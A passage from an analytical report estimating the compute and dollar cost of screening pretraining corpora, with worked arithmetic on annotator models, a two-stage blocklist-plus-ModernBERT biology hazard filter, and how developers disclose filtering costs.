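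If Essential AI had used the version that outputs only scores, the run would have taken about 35,000 GPU-hours instead of 90,000 (arithmetic). Hojel and colleagues chose written answers for their first version and say they hope to look into score-only output. A hazard screen usually needs one score per document, so a developer has little reason to generate written answers for the whole pool.

The 90,000 GPU-hours don't cover the full text of long documents. When a document exceeds 30,000 characters, the model receives 10,000 from the beginning, 10,000 from a random point in the middle and 10,000 from the end, so it would receive only a tenth of a 300,000-character thesis. The limit is about 7,500 tokens, compared with 512 in the Gaperon run.

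### Why a larger annotator can cost only slightly more

The three propella-1 models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each one labels 18 properties of a document, including writing quality, commercial bias, presence of personal data and a general safety rating. The models accept up to 64,000 tokens, so they can process most long documents whole. The 4-billion-parameter model processes 27 documents per second on one H100, or 10.3 GPU-hours per million documents.

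The table gives GPU-hours per million documents for each model. The 8-bit version stores numbers less precisely to save time, with negligible effect on the labels.

| Parameters | H100, 8-bit | H100, 16-bit | A100, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 10.3 | 12.4 | 27.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 7.1 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| 0.6 billion | Not listed | 7.0 | 12.9 |

Idahl and colleagues attribute the speed mainly to the reading stage, because the input is a full document and the output is a compact form. Their measurements work out to about 1,860 tokens read and 144 written per document, so reading accounts for 93% of both the tokens and the computation. But writing a token takes longer than reading one, so the token counts alone don't show how GPU time is divided between the two.

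The H100's peak speed sets a minimum for the time spent reading. In 16-bit mode, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, reads 41,600 tokens per second at 8 billion FLOPs each, which is 34% of the peak. Reading must therefore take at least a third of its time, and about two-thirds if the GPU runs at half its peak speed while reading. For the smallest model, reading takes at least 9% of the time, and about 18% at half the peak. These fractions would be lower if the software reused its work on the instructions. Reading may well take most of the largest model's time, but the smallest model probably spends most of its time on writing and overheads.

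This would explain why the small models save so little. Going from 4 billion parameters to 0.6 billion cuts the arithmetic per token almost sevenfold but reduces GPU-hours by less than half. The score for agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger reference model, also falls from 0.779 to 0.729 out of 1. A developer who has decided to generate a form for each document would gain little by choosing the smallest model.

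Labeling FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens with the 8-bit model would take about 146,000 H100-hours, or 24 times as many as FineWeb-Edu's encoder. The model processes 50,100 tokens per second, but about 800 of the 1,860 tokens in each prompt are instructions, which leaves 1,060 tokens of document text. If every token were document text, the job would take about 83,000 H100-hours (arithmetic).

A large run supports the benchmark's figure of 27.0 A100-hours per million documents, which came from just 5,000 documents. Idahl and colleagues used 3,936 A100s to annotate about 500 million documents in roughly 3.5 hours, or 27.6 A100-hours per million.

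Without fine-tuning, the models' instructions would take far more compute. The full annotation guide used to create the training labels has about 14,000 tokens, and putting it in front of every document would multiply the tokens processed by about eight (our calculation), unless the software stored the result. Fine-tuning each model took only a few hours on four H100s. To screen for hazards, propella-1 would still need work, because it gives a single rating for all inappropriate or harmful content. Idahl and colleagues warn that its safety labels are no substitute for a dedicated moderation system.

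### What longer answers add

Some pipelines need the model to write more than a label. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) add first-person comments to training documents so that a model picks up a chosen set of values during pretraining. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote comments for 51.4 million documents. The comments average 53 tokens, with a cap of 128.

The annotated documents average about 1,070 tokens, but the generator reads only the text before a randomly chosen point, about 540 tokens of a typical document. In Essential-Web, writing a token takes 30 times as long as reading one. At that ratio, writing 53 tokens takes as long as reading 1,590, or about three times as long as reading the document text. Asking for a one-token verdict instead would cut the calculated GPU time by almost three-quarters. These figures are rough because the ratio comes from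 a different model and the calculation leaves out the shared instructions.

Minder and colleagues saved compute by running the generator on only a tenth of their documents. They first used an existing safety classifier to score all roughly 500 million documents from 0 to 5. They then ran the generator on every document that scored 3 or more, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and on an equal amount of harmless text. A hazard screen that uses a large model to generate explanations for its verdicts could similarly save compute by generating them only for documents that a smaller classifier has flagged.

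### The 46-million-dollar estimate

The cost of labelling with a commercial model depends on the provider's prices as well as on compute. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted a corpus limited to what American children learn up to fifth grade. They estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu with Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so that comes to about $35 per million tokens.

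The estimate multiplies $0.0066 per sample by 6.95 billion samples. That price covers an ensemble of prompts whose answers the researchers combine by majority vote. Three initial prompts together cost $0.0035 per sample, three optimised versions cost $0.0014, and one further prompt, optimised by another method, costs $0.0017. Multiplying the last prompt's price by the same number of samples gives a total of $11.8 million. The researchers found that no set-up was much more accurate than the others, so this lower total is arguably the better guide to the cost.

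The sample count is harder to reconcile with the size of the corpus. If 6.95 billion samples make up 1.3 trillion tokens, they average 187 tokens each, less than a fifth of a typical web page. The samples could be excerpts, since the researchers describe the model's input as a text snippet. But their main filters left about 100 billion tokens from at most 266 million samples, or at least 376 tokens per sample. If FineWeb-Edu's pages average 1,000 tokens, the corpus has about 1.3 billion pages, and the total cost falls to $8.6 million for the ensemble or $2.2 million for the single prompt (arithmetic).

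Li, Zeller and colleagues don't give a price per token or prompt lengths, so a list price alone isn't enough to reproduce the $0.0066. The calculation also assumes that a full page costs the same as one of their samples. If the samples were much shorter, a page would cost more.

The table compares ways of labelling 1.3 trillion tokens. All the totals are calculations that assume 1.3 billion pages for Gemini and an invented price of $2 per GPU-hour for every GPU.

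| Method | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder at the FineWeb-Edu rate | 520 | $1,000 |
| Essential AI's 0.5-billion-parameter model | 4,900 | $9,800 |
| propella-1 with 4 billion parameters, 8-bit | 12,700 | $25,000 |
| 70-billion-parameter judge at 10% to 40% utilisation | 204,000–818,000 | $0.4–1.6 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash, single prompt | – | $2.2 million |
| Gemini 3 Flash, full ensemble | – | $8.6 million |

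Even with the lower page count, a single Gemini prompt costs almost 90 times as much as propella-1. For a small project, labeling can cost far more than training. The LittleLearner model has 5 billion parameters and trained for 100 hours on eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. At a high price of $10 per GPU-hour, training cost $8,000, so even the $2.2 million labeling estimate is 275 times the cost of training (arithmetic). The ratio is high partly because the researchers kept only 88 billion of the 1.3 trillion tokens. Cost is a problem for larger developers too, and Anthropic found its large model too expensive for a full scan.

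### The cheaper pipeline behind LittleLearner

Li, Zeller and colleagues used Gemini only to label a subset, at a cost of $0.0066 per sample, or $6,600 per million. Adding worked examples to the prompts roughly doubled the cost without improving accuracy, so they left the examples out.

Before any classifier ran, a simple rule dropped samples in which more than 5% of the words are learned after age 12, according to published ratings. A fastText classifier trained on the Gemini labels then sorted the remaining text by grade. About 266 million samples received the same grade from the word ratings and fastText, and these went on to ModernBERT, an encoder that costs 50 times as much to run.

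The saving depends on what fraction of the pool fastText passes on to ModernBERT. That fraction is 4% of samples if the pool had 6.95 billion samples and 20% if it had 1.3 billion. If fastText read the whole pool, running both classifiers cost between 3 and 11 times as much as running fastText alone, compared with 50 times for running ModernBERT on everything (arithmetic). ModernBERT accounts for most of the combined cost, so making fastText faster would save little.

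The last two steps used no classifier. Pattern matching removed another 0.1% of the documents because they contained algebra or other advanced notation, and a list of advanced terms helped cut the remaining text to the size the researchers needed.

On a test set of 460 graded passages, the finished pipeline let through none above fifth grade but also rejected about 65% of the suitable ones. On a second set, it kept 2.48% of 6,000 passages that were too advanced by their grade labels, but only three of the passages it kept clearly contained advanced concepts. Losing so much suitable text was acceptable because FineWeb-Edu had more than the researchers needed.

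In LittleLearner, fastText passes on the text that the developer hopes to keep, so its mistakes mostly waste usable documents. In a hazard screen built the same way, the first filter would pass on suspicious documents, and any dangerous page it missed would go into the training set without the better classifier reading it. The developer would therefore need a low threshold for suspicion, which would send a larger fraction of documents to the better classifier and raise the cost.

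## The cost of one biology filter, worked through

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage hazard filter of this kind and published a line-by-line account of the compute it used. The team came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In 2025 they released a set of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on filtered text and some on unfiltered. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data, a final mixture with more scientific papers and worked questions. Filtering didn't shorten training, because the researchers repeated some of the remaining text to bring every model to 550 billion tokens.

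With both stages applied to all the data, the model's average accuracy on two tests of weapons-related biology knowledge fell from 39.66% to 30.50%, but its average on general benchmarks did not fall.

### How the two stages work

The first stage is a blocklist of technical terms. O'Brien and colleagues started from a public collection of biology papers split into two groups, one containing knowledge relevant to biological weapons and the other covering general biology. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, extract terms from 15,231 papers in the first group, then check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept the 6,178 terms that had at least 40% of their occurrences in the weapons-related papers.

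A program searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two go straight into the training set, and the rest go to the second stage. The second stage received 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the 89 million annealing documents, which works out to about 43 million in all. The search runs on CPUs and compares strings of characters, so it adds no floating-point operations, however long it takes.

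The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters and an input window of 8,192 tokens, according to *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024). O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 documents. These included the sorted papers, versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. The researchers set a low threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred removing harmless text to missing hazardous text.

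The second stage mainly returns harmless documents to the training set. In the annealing data, it removed 4.96% of documents and returned almost half of those the blocklist had caught. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed only 2.02% and used the same amount of compute.

In the researchers' tests, the blocklist caught about 98% of hazardous documents, but this is weak evidence of how well it works on ordinary web pages. The blocklist had already escalated every web page in the test set, so none of them could count as a miss. The published rates support this, since they imply about 194 missed documents both with and without the web pages (arithmetic).

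### The expected cost of a two-stage filter

The cost of a filter with two stages is:

cost = pool × (c₁ + f × c₂)

Here c₁ is the cost per token of the first stage, c₂ is the cost per token of the second, and f is the escalated fraction, the share of the pool's tokens that the first stage passes on. The first stage runs on every token, so its cost doesn't depend on f. Using both stages costs less than running the second stage on the whole pool whenever c₁ is smaller than (1 − f) × c₂.

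By the 2n rule, ModernBERT-Large needs about 0.79 billion FLOPs per token. By the 6N rule, training one of these models, which have exactly 6.86 billion parameters, takes about 41.2 billion. These figures imply that running the classifier on the whole corpus would have taken 1.9% as many FLOPs as training, and that if it read only 8.42% of the tokens, it took 0.16%. The blocklist therefore saves compute equal to less than 2% of training.

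The saving would be much larger with a large language model in the second stage. A 70-billion-parameter judge needs 140 billion FLOPs per token, before counting instructions and answers, which is more than three times what training takes here. Running it on 8.42% of the tokens instead of all of them would reduce its compute to 29% of that used for training (arithmetic).

### The published FLOP table

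O'Brien and colleagues break down the compute for the most compute-intensive version of their filter, which applies both stages to the pretraining and annealing data. The first two columns below reproduce their table, and the other columns are calculated from it.

| Job | FLOPs | Part of the filter's total | Share of training | Type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B distillation | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% | 0.14% | One-off |
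| Llama 3.3 70B synthetic data generation | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% | 0.42% | One-off |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% | 0.02% | One-off |
| Filtering the pretraining data | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% | 0.22% | Running |
| Filtering the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% | 0.02% | Running |
| Published total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 100% | 0.83% | |

The five lines add up to 2.61 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, slightly less than the published total, presumably because of rounding. The "Distillation" line seems to cover the labeling of about 75,000 web pages by Llama 3.3 70B, the teacher model. Dividing the filter's total by the researchers' figure for training, 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs, gives the 0.83% they report.

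About 70% of the filter's compute went into building it. Generating labels and synthetic documents and training the classifier took a one-off 1.84 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Running the filter took another 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which works out to 0.25% of the language model's training compute.

The paper's main text attributes the whole 0.83% to "ModernBERT filtering", and the version O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 uses the same wording. A reader who takes 0.83% as the compute needed to run the classifier and scales it up to a larger corpus will overestimate that compute by a factor of about 3.4 (our calculation).

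The paper's two featured models used less compute for filtering than this. One, the Weak Filter, uses only the blocklist for pretraining data and applies the classifier only to annealing data. Its filtering took 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.61% of training compute. About 96% of that is one-off, because the classifier processed only documents from the final 50 billion tokens (arithmetic).

The other, the Strong Filter, removes everything the blocklist catches. It doesn't need a classifier, so the only GPU work is producing the list. The table doesn't show that work separately, and it may be included in one of the Llama lines or missing. Assuming an illustrative 10,000 tokens per paper, extracting terms from 15,231 papers would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.07% of training compute (arithmetic). Checking each term would add a little more.

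### Training compute with and without recomputation

The 0.83% figure depends on how O'Brien and colleagues counted training compute. They found that their runs performed about 8.32 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of the usual 6, and they attribute most of the difference to activation checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results to save memory.

Repeating the whole forward pass accounts for 8 of the 8.32. Attention could account for the remaining 0.32. The models process 2,048 tokens at a time and have a width of 4,096, so the T/8D rule puts attention at a sixteenth of the other compute, which would add 0.5 (arithmetic).

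With the usual factor of 6, training takes 2.26 × 10²² FLOPs. The filter's share of training compute rises to 1.16%, and the share for running it rises to 0.34% (arithmetic). The higher training figure is closer to the work the GPUs did, while the lower one allows a fair comparison with models that didn't use checkpointing. The claim that the filter used less than 1% of training compute is true only with the higher figure.

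### How many tokens reached the classifier

The formula for a two-stage filter uses the fraction of tokens escalated, but O'Brien and colleagues report the fraction of documents. We can estimate the token fraction from their FLOP figures. At 0.79 billion FLOPs per token, 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs is enough for ModernBERT-Large to read 97 billion tokens, or about 18% of the 550 billion, which is twice the share of documents.

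Escalated documents that are longer than average would explain the difference. A long text is more likely to contain two blocklist terms, and the terms come from scientific papers, which tend to be long. The average pretraining document has about 1,220 tokens. The escalated ones would need to average about 2,540 (arithmetic), which is plausible for a mix of papers, reports and long articles.

The classifier may also have processed more tokens than the documents contain. Software often pads short texts to the length of the longest one in a batch, and if it cuts documents into overlapping chunks, the classifier processes some passages twice.

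A third explanation, that the multiplier was 4.16, half of 8.32, fits the numbers better than either of these. Multiplying 4.16 by 395 million parameters and by 8.42% of 500 billion tokens gives 6.92 × 10¹⁹, which matches the published figure to three digits. The same calculation for the annealing data gives 7.69 × 10¹⁸, within about 1% of the published 7.77 × 10¹⁸.

This suggests that the researchers took the classifier's forward pass to be half of the 8.32 and assumed that escalated documents are of average length. An error in their appendix would explain the half: it counts two FLOPs per parameter per token for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. The backward pass takes about four, and the 8.32 also includes the repeated forward pass.

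If they calculated the figure that way, the 18% results from the counting method and isn't evidence about the documents. Running the filter would then take about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 0.12% of their figure for training, provided that escalated documents are of average length. If those documents are twice as long as average, the two errors roughly cancel and the published figure is about right (arithmetic). Counting the tokens in escalated documents would settle the question.

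### Which model wrote the synthetic documents

The largest line in the table is for generating synthetic data, and the sources are inconsistent about which model did this. The table and a blog post about the work by O'Brien and colleagues both name Llama 3.3 70B. But the appendix on how they made the classifier's training set names Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much smaller model, as the one that rewrote papers as lectures, exams and articles.

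The figure of 1.33 × 10²⁰ FLOPs makes sense only for the larger model, which needs 140 billion FLOPs per token. Divided among the roughly 90,000 rewritten documents in the training, validation and test sets, it works out to about 10,600 tokens read and written per document, which is reasonable for a scientific paper and its rewritten version. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 billion FLOPs per token, so the same total would imply 92,500 tokens per document, which is far too many.

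The researchers evidently calculated this line for a model with 70 billion parameters. If the smaller model did the work, the line should be about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, and the total would be 0.45% of training compute instead of 0.83%. One-off compute would then make up 46% of the total instead of 70% (arithmetic).

For a developer planning a similar filter, the choice of model for the synthetic data may matter more than the escalated fraction. Switching from 70 billion to 8 billion parameters would save about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, more than the total compute used to run the classifier. The saving is worthwhile only if the smaller model's documents train the classifier equally well.

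### The same filter in GPU-hours

O'Brien and colleagues report in a footnote that the complete filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or about 2,880 H100-hours. They put training at about 15,632 H100-hours, so filtering used about 18% as many GPU-hours as training. This comparison does not appear in the paper.

The filtering time is the length of a job multiplied by the size of the cluster, but the training time is a less direct figure. The researchers calculated it by dividing 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs by the average speed they had measured, 558 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, so it leaves out any time lost to crashes and restarts. If training took longer in practice, the filter's share was somewhat below 18%.

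However, the 2,880 hours probably exclude the one-off work of generating the labels and synthetic documents and training the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues write in the blog post that they used no large language models in the main filtering run. The one-off work would take about 130 H100-hours at 40% utilisation or 515 at 10%, which adds one to three percentage points to the share (arithmetic).

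The 18% should therefore be compared with the 0.25% for running the classifier. The two differ by a factor of about 75 because the GPUs were used that much more fully in training than in filtering. During training, they performed 56% of the arithmetic they could have done, including the recomputation. During filtering, 80 H100s could have performed 1.03 × 10²² FLOPs in 1.5 days, and the classifier needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or 0.75% of that. If the published count is twice what it should be, utilisation during filtering was about 0.36% (arithmetic).

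Both values are far below those for other encoder runs. The FineWeb-Edu run reached at most 14% of the H100's peak under the earlier assumptions, and even the slow *CCI3.0-HQ* run reached about 7% of the A100's. At the *CCI3.0-HQ* rate of 6.5 A100-hours per million documents, scoring 43 million escalated documents would take about 280 GPU-hours. Doubling that to allow for longer documents gives 560, still only a fifth of what O'Brien and colleagues report (arithmetic).

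### Why the GPUs did so little arithmetic

The most likely cause is that the GPUs stood idle while the CPUs searched for blocklist terms. The researchers describe the 1.5 days as the time for the complete run, which includes that search, a first stage that can't use GPUs. If they reserved the whole cluster from the start, each hour of the search counts as 80 GPU-hours.

The search could take most of the 1.5 days, depending on how it was programmed. If each machine with eight H100s also has 100 CPU cores, the cluster has 1,000. At the speed of DCLM's and FineWeb's filtering rules, 0.7 to 1.5 CPU-hours per billion tokens, those cores would process 550 billion tokens in less than an hour. To take 36 hours, the search would need about 65 CPU-hours per billion tokens, which is more than Trafilatura needs to extract text from raw HTML (arithmetic). A search could be that slow if it scanned the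 text separately for each of the 6,178 terms instead of finding them all in one pass.

Other causes could have contributed:

- The classifier may have run in 32-bit precision, as it did in training. An H100 does this kind of arithmetic much more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic behind its quoted peak speed.
- Splitting documents into chunks and tokens, reading them from storage and writing the results all take time, and none of it appears in a FLOP count.
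- The run may have included failed jobs or repeated passes, or may have used only some of the 80 GPUs for part of the time.

O'Brien and colleagues don't report how the 1.5 days divide between the two stages, how many GPUs the classifier ran on or how many tokens it processed per second. Without these figures, it is impossible to tell how much of the 18% would apply to another developer. The team also had little reason to make the run faster, because the cloud company CoreWeave had donated the GPUs for developing the filters, and a job that takes a day and a half doesn't need to be faster if it only has to run once.

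A better set-up could greatly reduce the share. At 10% utilisation, the classifier would take 216 H100-hours, or 1.4% of the training time. The search could run beforehand on machines without GPUs. Even if it took the full 36,000 CPU-hours in the example above, the two stages together would cost about $2,200, or 7% of the cost of training, at the invented prices of 5 cents per CPU-hour and $2 per H100-hour. The actual run would cost $5,760 at the same prices, or 18% (arithmetic).

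The GPU-hours also raise doubts about whether the first stage saved anything in practice. The 2,880 hours come to 5.2 H100-hours per billion tokens over the whole pool. That is 13 times the rate for FineWeb-Edu's encoder, which had no first stage. ModernBERT-Large is about four times the size of an encoder with 0.1 billion parameters, so multiplying the FineWeb-Edu rate by four suggests that it could score all 550 billion tokens in about 880 H100-hours.

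An estimate like this could easily be off by a factor of three, as the encoder runs showed, but even then the classifier alone would take no longer than the two stages did. In the formula, c₁ is zero in FLOPs but may be larger than c₂ in GPU-hours if the GPUs have to wait for the first stage. A developer who uses a blocklist to save GPU time therefore needs it to run fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

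### What other developers disclose

Published costs for hazard screening are rare. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in a 2025 blog post that some companies report filtering their pretraining data for safety but that none describe their methods or how much they remove. The researchers cited competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits as reasons for companies to keep quiet about pretraining.

The recent *Beam Model Technical Report* discloses a great deal about training. Beam is an open-weight model from the company Reflection, with 23.4 billion active parameters. Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, which works out to about 3.2 million GPU-hours. The report even gives the median time from a crash to the next training step, 9.7 minutes.

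The account of safety filtering, by contrast, is one paragraph long and gives no compute figure. Reflection removed sexual content and personal data from the corpus, and removed duplicates to reduce memorisation. It plans to add detection for individual harms, so it apparently did not put Beam's pretraining data through a screen for weapons-related biology like the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

Reflection used three other classifiers, all lightweight, to score 97 billion web documents for mathematics, code and science, about 200 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues screened (arithmetic). The description of this work gives the number of tokens left after each step but no processor-hours.

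Research papers on safer pretraining tend to report the compute used for training but not for preparing the data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) includes a compute statement for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. Each pretraining run took 32 H100s for six to seven days, which works out to about 4,600 to 5,400 H100-hours, and fine-tuning took four H100s for four hours. The statement also lists the GPU used for evaluation, but it doesn't include labelling or rewriting the training text.

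Some of these papers measure compute, but for a different purpose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning it takes to restore an ability that filtering removed from a model of protein sequences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, estimate how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered one on the filtered subject. Both figures concern the effort of acquiring the hazardous ability, so they can't be used to budget for a filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a comparable filter at Anthropic for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

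A company that wants to keep its corpus secret has a reason to withhold GPU-hours in particular, because anyone who knows the classifier and the GPU model can use them to roughly estimate the size of the pool. A percentage of training FLOPs reveals less if the company doesn't publish its training compute. That percentage would still be useful to other developers if the company also reported the escalated fraction and gave separate figures for one-off and recurring compute.

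## Which costs belong in the share

Before publishing a screening percentage, a developer has to decide which text counts as screened, which experiments to include in the filter's compute, and which training runs' compute to divide by. Depending on these decisions, the share for the same screen can range from about 1% to more than 100%.

### Pool or training set

If an encoder reads every token of the pool once, its share of training FLOPs is:

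share = (P ÷ D) × n ÷ (3N)

Here P is the number of tokens in the pool, D is the number of tokens the model processes in training (counting repeats), n is the encoder's parameter count, and N is the model's parameter count.

The invented developer from the earlier example trains a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and screens with a 150-million-parameter encoder. Here, those tokens are the best tenth of a 10-trillion-token pool, selected by a quality filter. Screening after the filter takes 1% as many FLOPs as training and, at the low utilisation assumed earlier, 10% as many GPU-hours. Screening before the filter covers the whole pool, so it takes 10% as many FLOPs as training and the same number of GPU-hours (arithmetic).

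A real pipeline can run the screen at more than two points. FineWeb shrank from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion and then 15 trillion, before the educational classifier of Penedo and colleagues kept 1.3 trillion. If a model reads those 1.3 trillion tokens once, the ratio of tokens screened to tokens trained on (P/D) is about 28, 15, 12 or 1 for a screen run on each of these four token counts in turn (arithmetic).

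Screening after quality filtering probably saves less when the screen has two stages. A quality filter that selects educational text is likely to raise the proportion of scientific pages, which contain more blocklist terms. Suppose a blocklist escalates 4% of the full pool but 8% of the tenth that the quality filter keeps. Screening first would then give the second stage five times as much text to process, rather than the ten times it would be if the escalation rates were equal.

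P can also be smaller than D when a model trains on the same text more than once. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper by the company PleIAs and several universities on synthetic training text, includes a 594-million-parameter comparison model trained on 9 billion tokens of Wikipedia text about 17 times. Screening that text with a 150-million-parameter encoder would take 8.4% of training FLOPs if the model trained on it once, but 0.5% with 17 repeats (arithmetic).

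A developer might still screen first for several reasons:

- The developer plans to change the quality filter. Every new version lets in pages that the screen hasn't read, and after enough versions the separate screens may cover much of the pool anyway.
- Other people will use the pool. Penedo and colleagues released all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and a screen on the educational subset would have done nothing for anyone who trained on the rest.
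- Rejected pages may return in another form. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text, and a hazardous page that failed the quality filter could enter the training set as a rewritten version.
- The screen is cheap. At the published fastText speeds and the invented price of 5 cents per CPU-hour, reading all 10 trillion tokens costs between $80 and $2,650, or 0.2% to 6% of the $41,700 that training costs in the example (arithmetic).

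Sampling a few pages from each website instead of reading them all would shrink the pool further, but it suits quality filtering better than hazard screening. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 3 million pages with ten classifiers for quality and topic, but didn't test a hazard classifier. The scores of three pages gave a useful estimate for the rest of the host (roughly, a website). But only about half of the variation in scores was between hosts, and the rest was between pages on the same host. A hazard screen that skipped a host because three sampled pages were harmless could therefore miss a dangerous protocol on a university's website.

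### Developing and testing the filter

A developer can test a classifier on labelled documents with little compute, but this doesn't show how training on the filtered text affects a language model. To measure that effect, the developer has to train models on that text, which can take more compute than running the classifier.

In *Ultra-FineWeb*, Wang and colleagues report that training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 1,200 H100-hours on 100 billion tokens and 4,600 on 380 billion. Shorter runs use less compute but can give misleading comparisons between datasets. Models trained on 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored higher on a test of common-sense sentence completion than those trained on FineWeb, but at 380 billion tokens FineWeb gave better results on that test and several others.

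Wang and colleagues' shortcut takes about 110 H100-hours per test. They start from a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, then continue training for 10 billion tokens, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mixture. The 110 hours apparently exclude training the starting model, which would take about 13,200 H100-hours at the rate of their 100-billion-token run. A developer who already has a suitable model would save compute from the first test, while one who had to train it for this purpose would save only from the thirteenth test onwards (our calculation).

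The shortcut doesn't transfer directly to hazard screening. A model trained on 1.1 trillion unscreened tokens may already have learned the hazardous material, so training it on ten billion clean tokens at the end wouldn't show what a filtered model would not have learned. The developer would need to start with a model trained on strictly filtered text, and could then test whether it learns anything dangerous from the pages the classifier lets through.

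The test model also has to be large enough to learn the hazardous material from unfiltered text. If it scores near chance with or without filtering, the test can't show whether the filter worked. O'Brien and colleagues' models were large enough to show a difference, but training each one took more than five times as many GPU-hours as the filtering run. A developer who already plans to release the filtered model needs one extra run, to train the unfiltered model for comparison. Counting that run as part of filtering would add 100 percentage points to filtering's share of training GPU-hours, raising it from 18% to 118%.

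For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models to compare versions of the data. This took an estimated 80,000 H100-hours, about 13 times the 6,000 needed to run the educational classifier on the corpus. But most of these models tested text extraction, deduplication and filtering rules, so it would be wrong to count all 80,000 hours towards the classifier. They confirmed the classifier's benefit by training a 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens. By our calculation, that run would take about 2,500 H100-hours at 40% utilisation or 5,000 at 20%, less than the classifier itself took in either case.

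*It's All Training* has the most useful compute record among these papers. It covers every cluster job related to SYNTH, a synthetic corpus that language models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The jobs took 16,044 H100-hours, of which 6,144.6 produced the final corpus.

| Category | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| Generating text | 10,804 |
| Training | 4,936 |
| Fine-tuning | 195 |
| Evaluation | 71 |
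| Embeddings | 39 |

At least 4,659 hours of generation, or 43%, must have gone into text outside the final corpus (calculated). A developer who disclosed only the successful run would have left out those hours.

The researchers also say that the total excludes two comparison models, which took about 1,960 GPU-hours, and 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote 133 million tokens to train the smaller generators. They attribute everything beyond the 6,144.6 hours to exploratory development. That description is too simple, because the ledger's training line seems to include the final models, and the three dense ones alone took about 1,880 hours (arithmetic).

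The ratio of total to final compute in SYNTH, 2.6, can't be applied to hazard filters, because generating text involves different trial and error from classifying it. Ratios also vary widely between projects. *IADR* (2026), a paper on simulating moving surfaces with neural networks, lists training runs totalling 284 GPU-hours but reports more than 2,900 for the whole project, a ratio of more than 10. The project total was given in response to a conference checklist that asks whether a project used more compute than its reported experiments. Published accounts of data filtering would be better if they answered the same question.

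### Labels that serve several models

A developer can reuse a hazard filter in two ways. Reusing the classifier on a new corpus avoids paying again for teacher labels, training and validation, but the classifier still has to read the new text. Reusing the scores for the same corpus avoids the reading as well. If one screen serves several models, the combined share is:

share = (one-off cost + running cost) ÷ total training cost of all the models

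In the invented example, the screen takes 2,080 GPU-hours, or 10% of the compute used to train one model. If the developer trains four models of the same size on the screened text, the share falls to 2.5%, and with ten models it falls to 1%.

When models of different sizes are trained on the same corpus, the ratio of corpus compute to training compute depends on how the corpus compute is divided among them. The SYNTH researchers divided it equally among four models, assigning 1,536 GPU-hours to each. That is 1.8 times the training compute for their 600-million-parameter model, which took 843 hours to train, and 8.7 times for their smallest, which has 56 million parameters and took about 176 hours. Dividing the corpus compute in proportion to training compute would give every model the same ratio, which makes more sense for reporting a percentage. An equal split is suitable for reporting the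 total compute used for each model.

One organisation can also reuse another's labels. GneissWeb is IBM's filtered version of FineWeb, and Common Crawl has used IBM's published tools to label the pages in its own archive. For quality labels, it used a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set, to look up IBM's decisions instead of running the quality classifiers again. Separate classifiers produced the topic labels for medicine, education, technology and science.

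People who use these labels also benefit from IBM's tests. IBM trained three 7-billion-parameter models on each of GneissWeb, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, with 350 billion tokens per model. At 40% utilisation, the nine runs would take about 93,000 H100-hours (calculated from model size and token count). Ostendorff used the quality labels to study six crawls without classifying their pages again.

The labels that Idahl and colleagues released are closer to what a hazard screen needs, because they include a general safety rating. They cover more than three billion documents. By our calculation, labeling that many with their 4-billion-parameter model would take about 31,000 H100-hours at its fastest published speed.

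Several changes force a developer to classify text again:

- **New text.** Common Crawl's GneissWeb labels cover crawls from 2013 up to one named CC-MAIN-2024-18. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages, none of them covered. At the FineWeb-Edu rate and 1,000 tokens per page, an encoder would need about 860 H100-hours to read them all, before any filtering reduced the number (arithmetic).
- **A new definition of the hazard.** Scores for weapons-related biology don't identify dangerous chemistry, although stored encoder vectors may make a new pass unnecessary.
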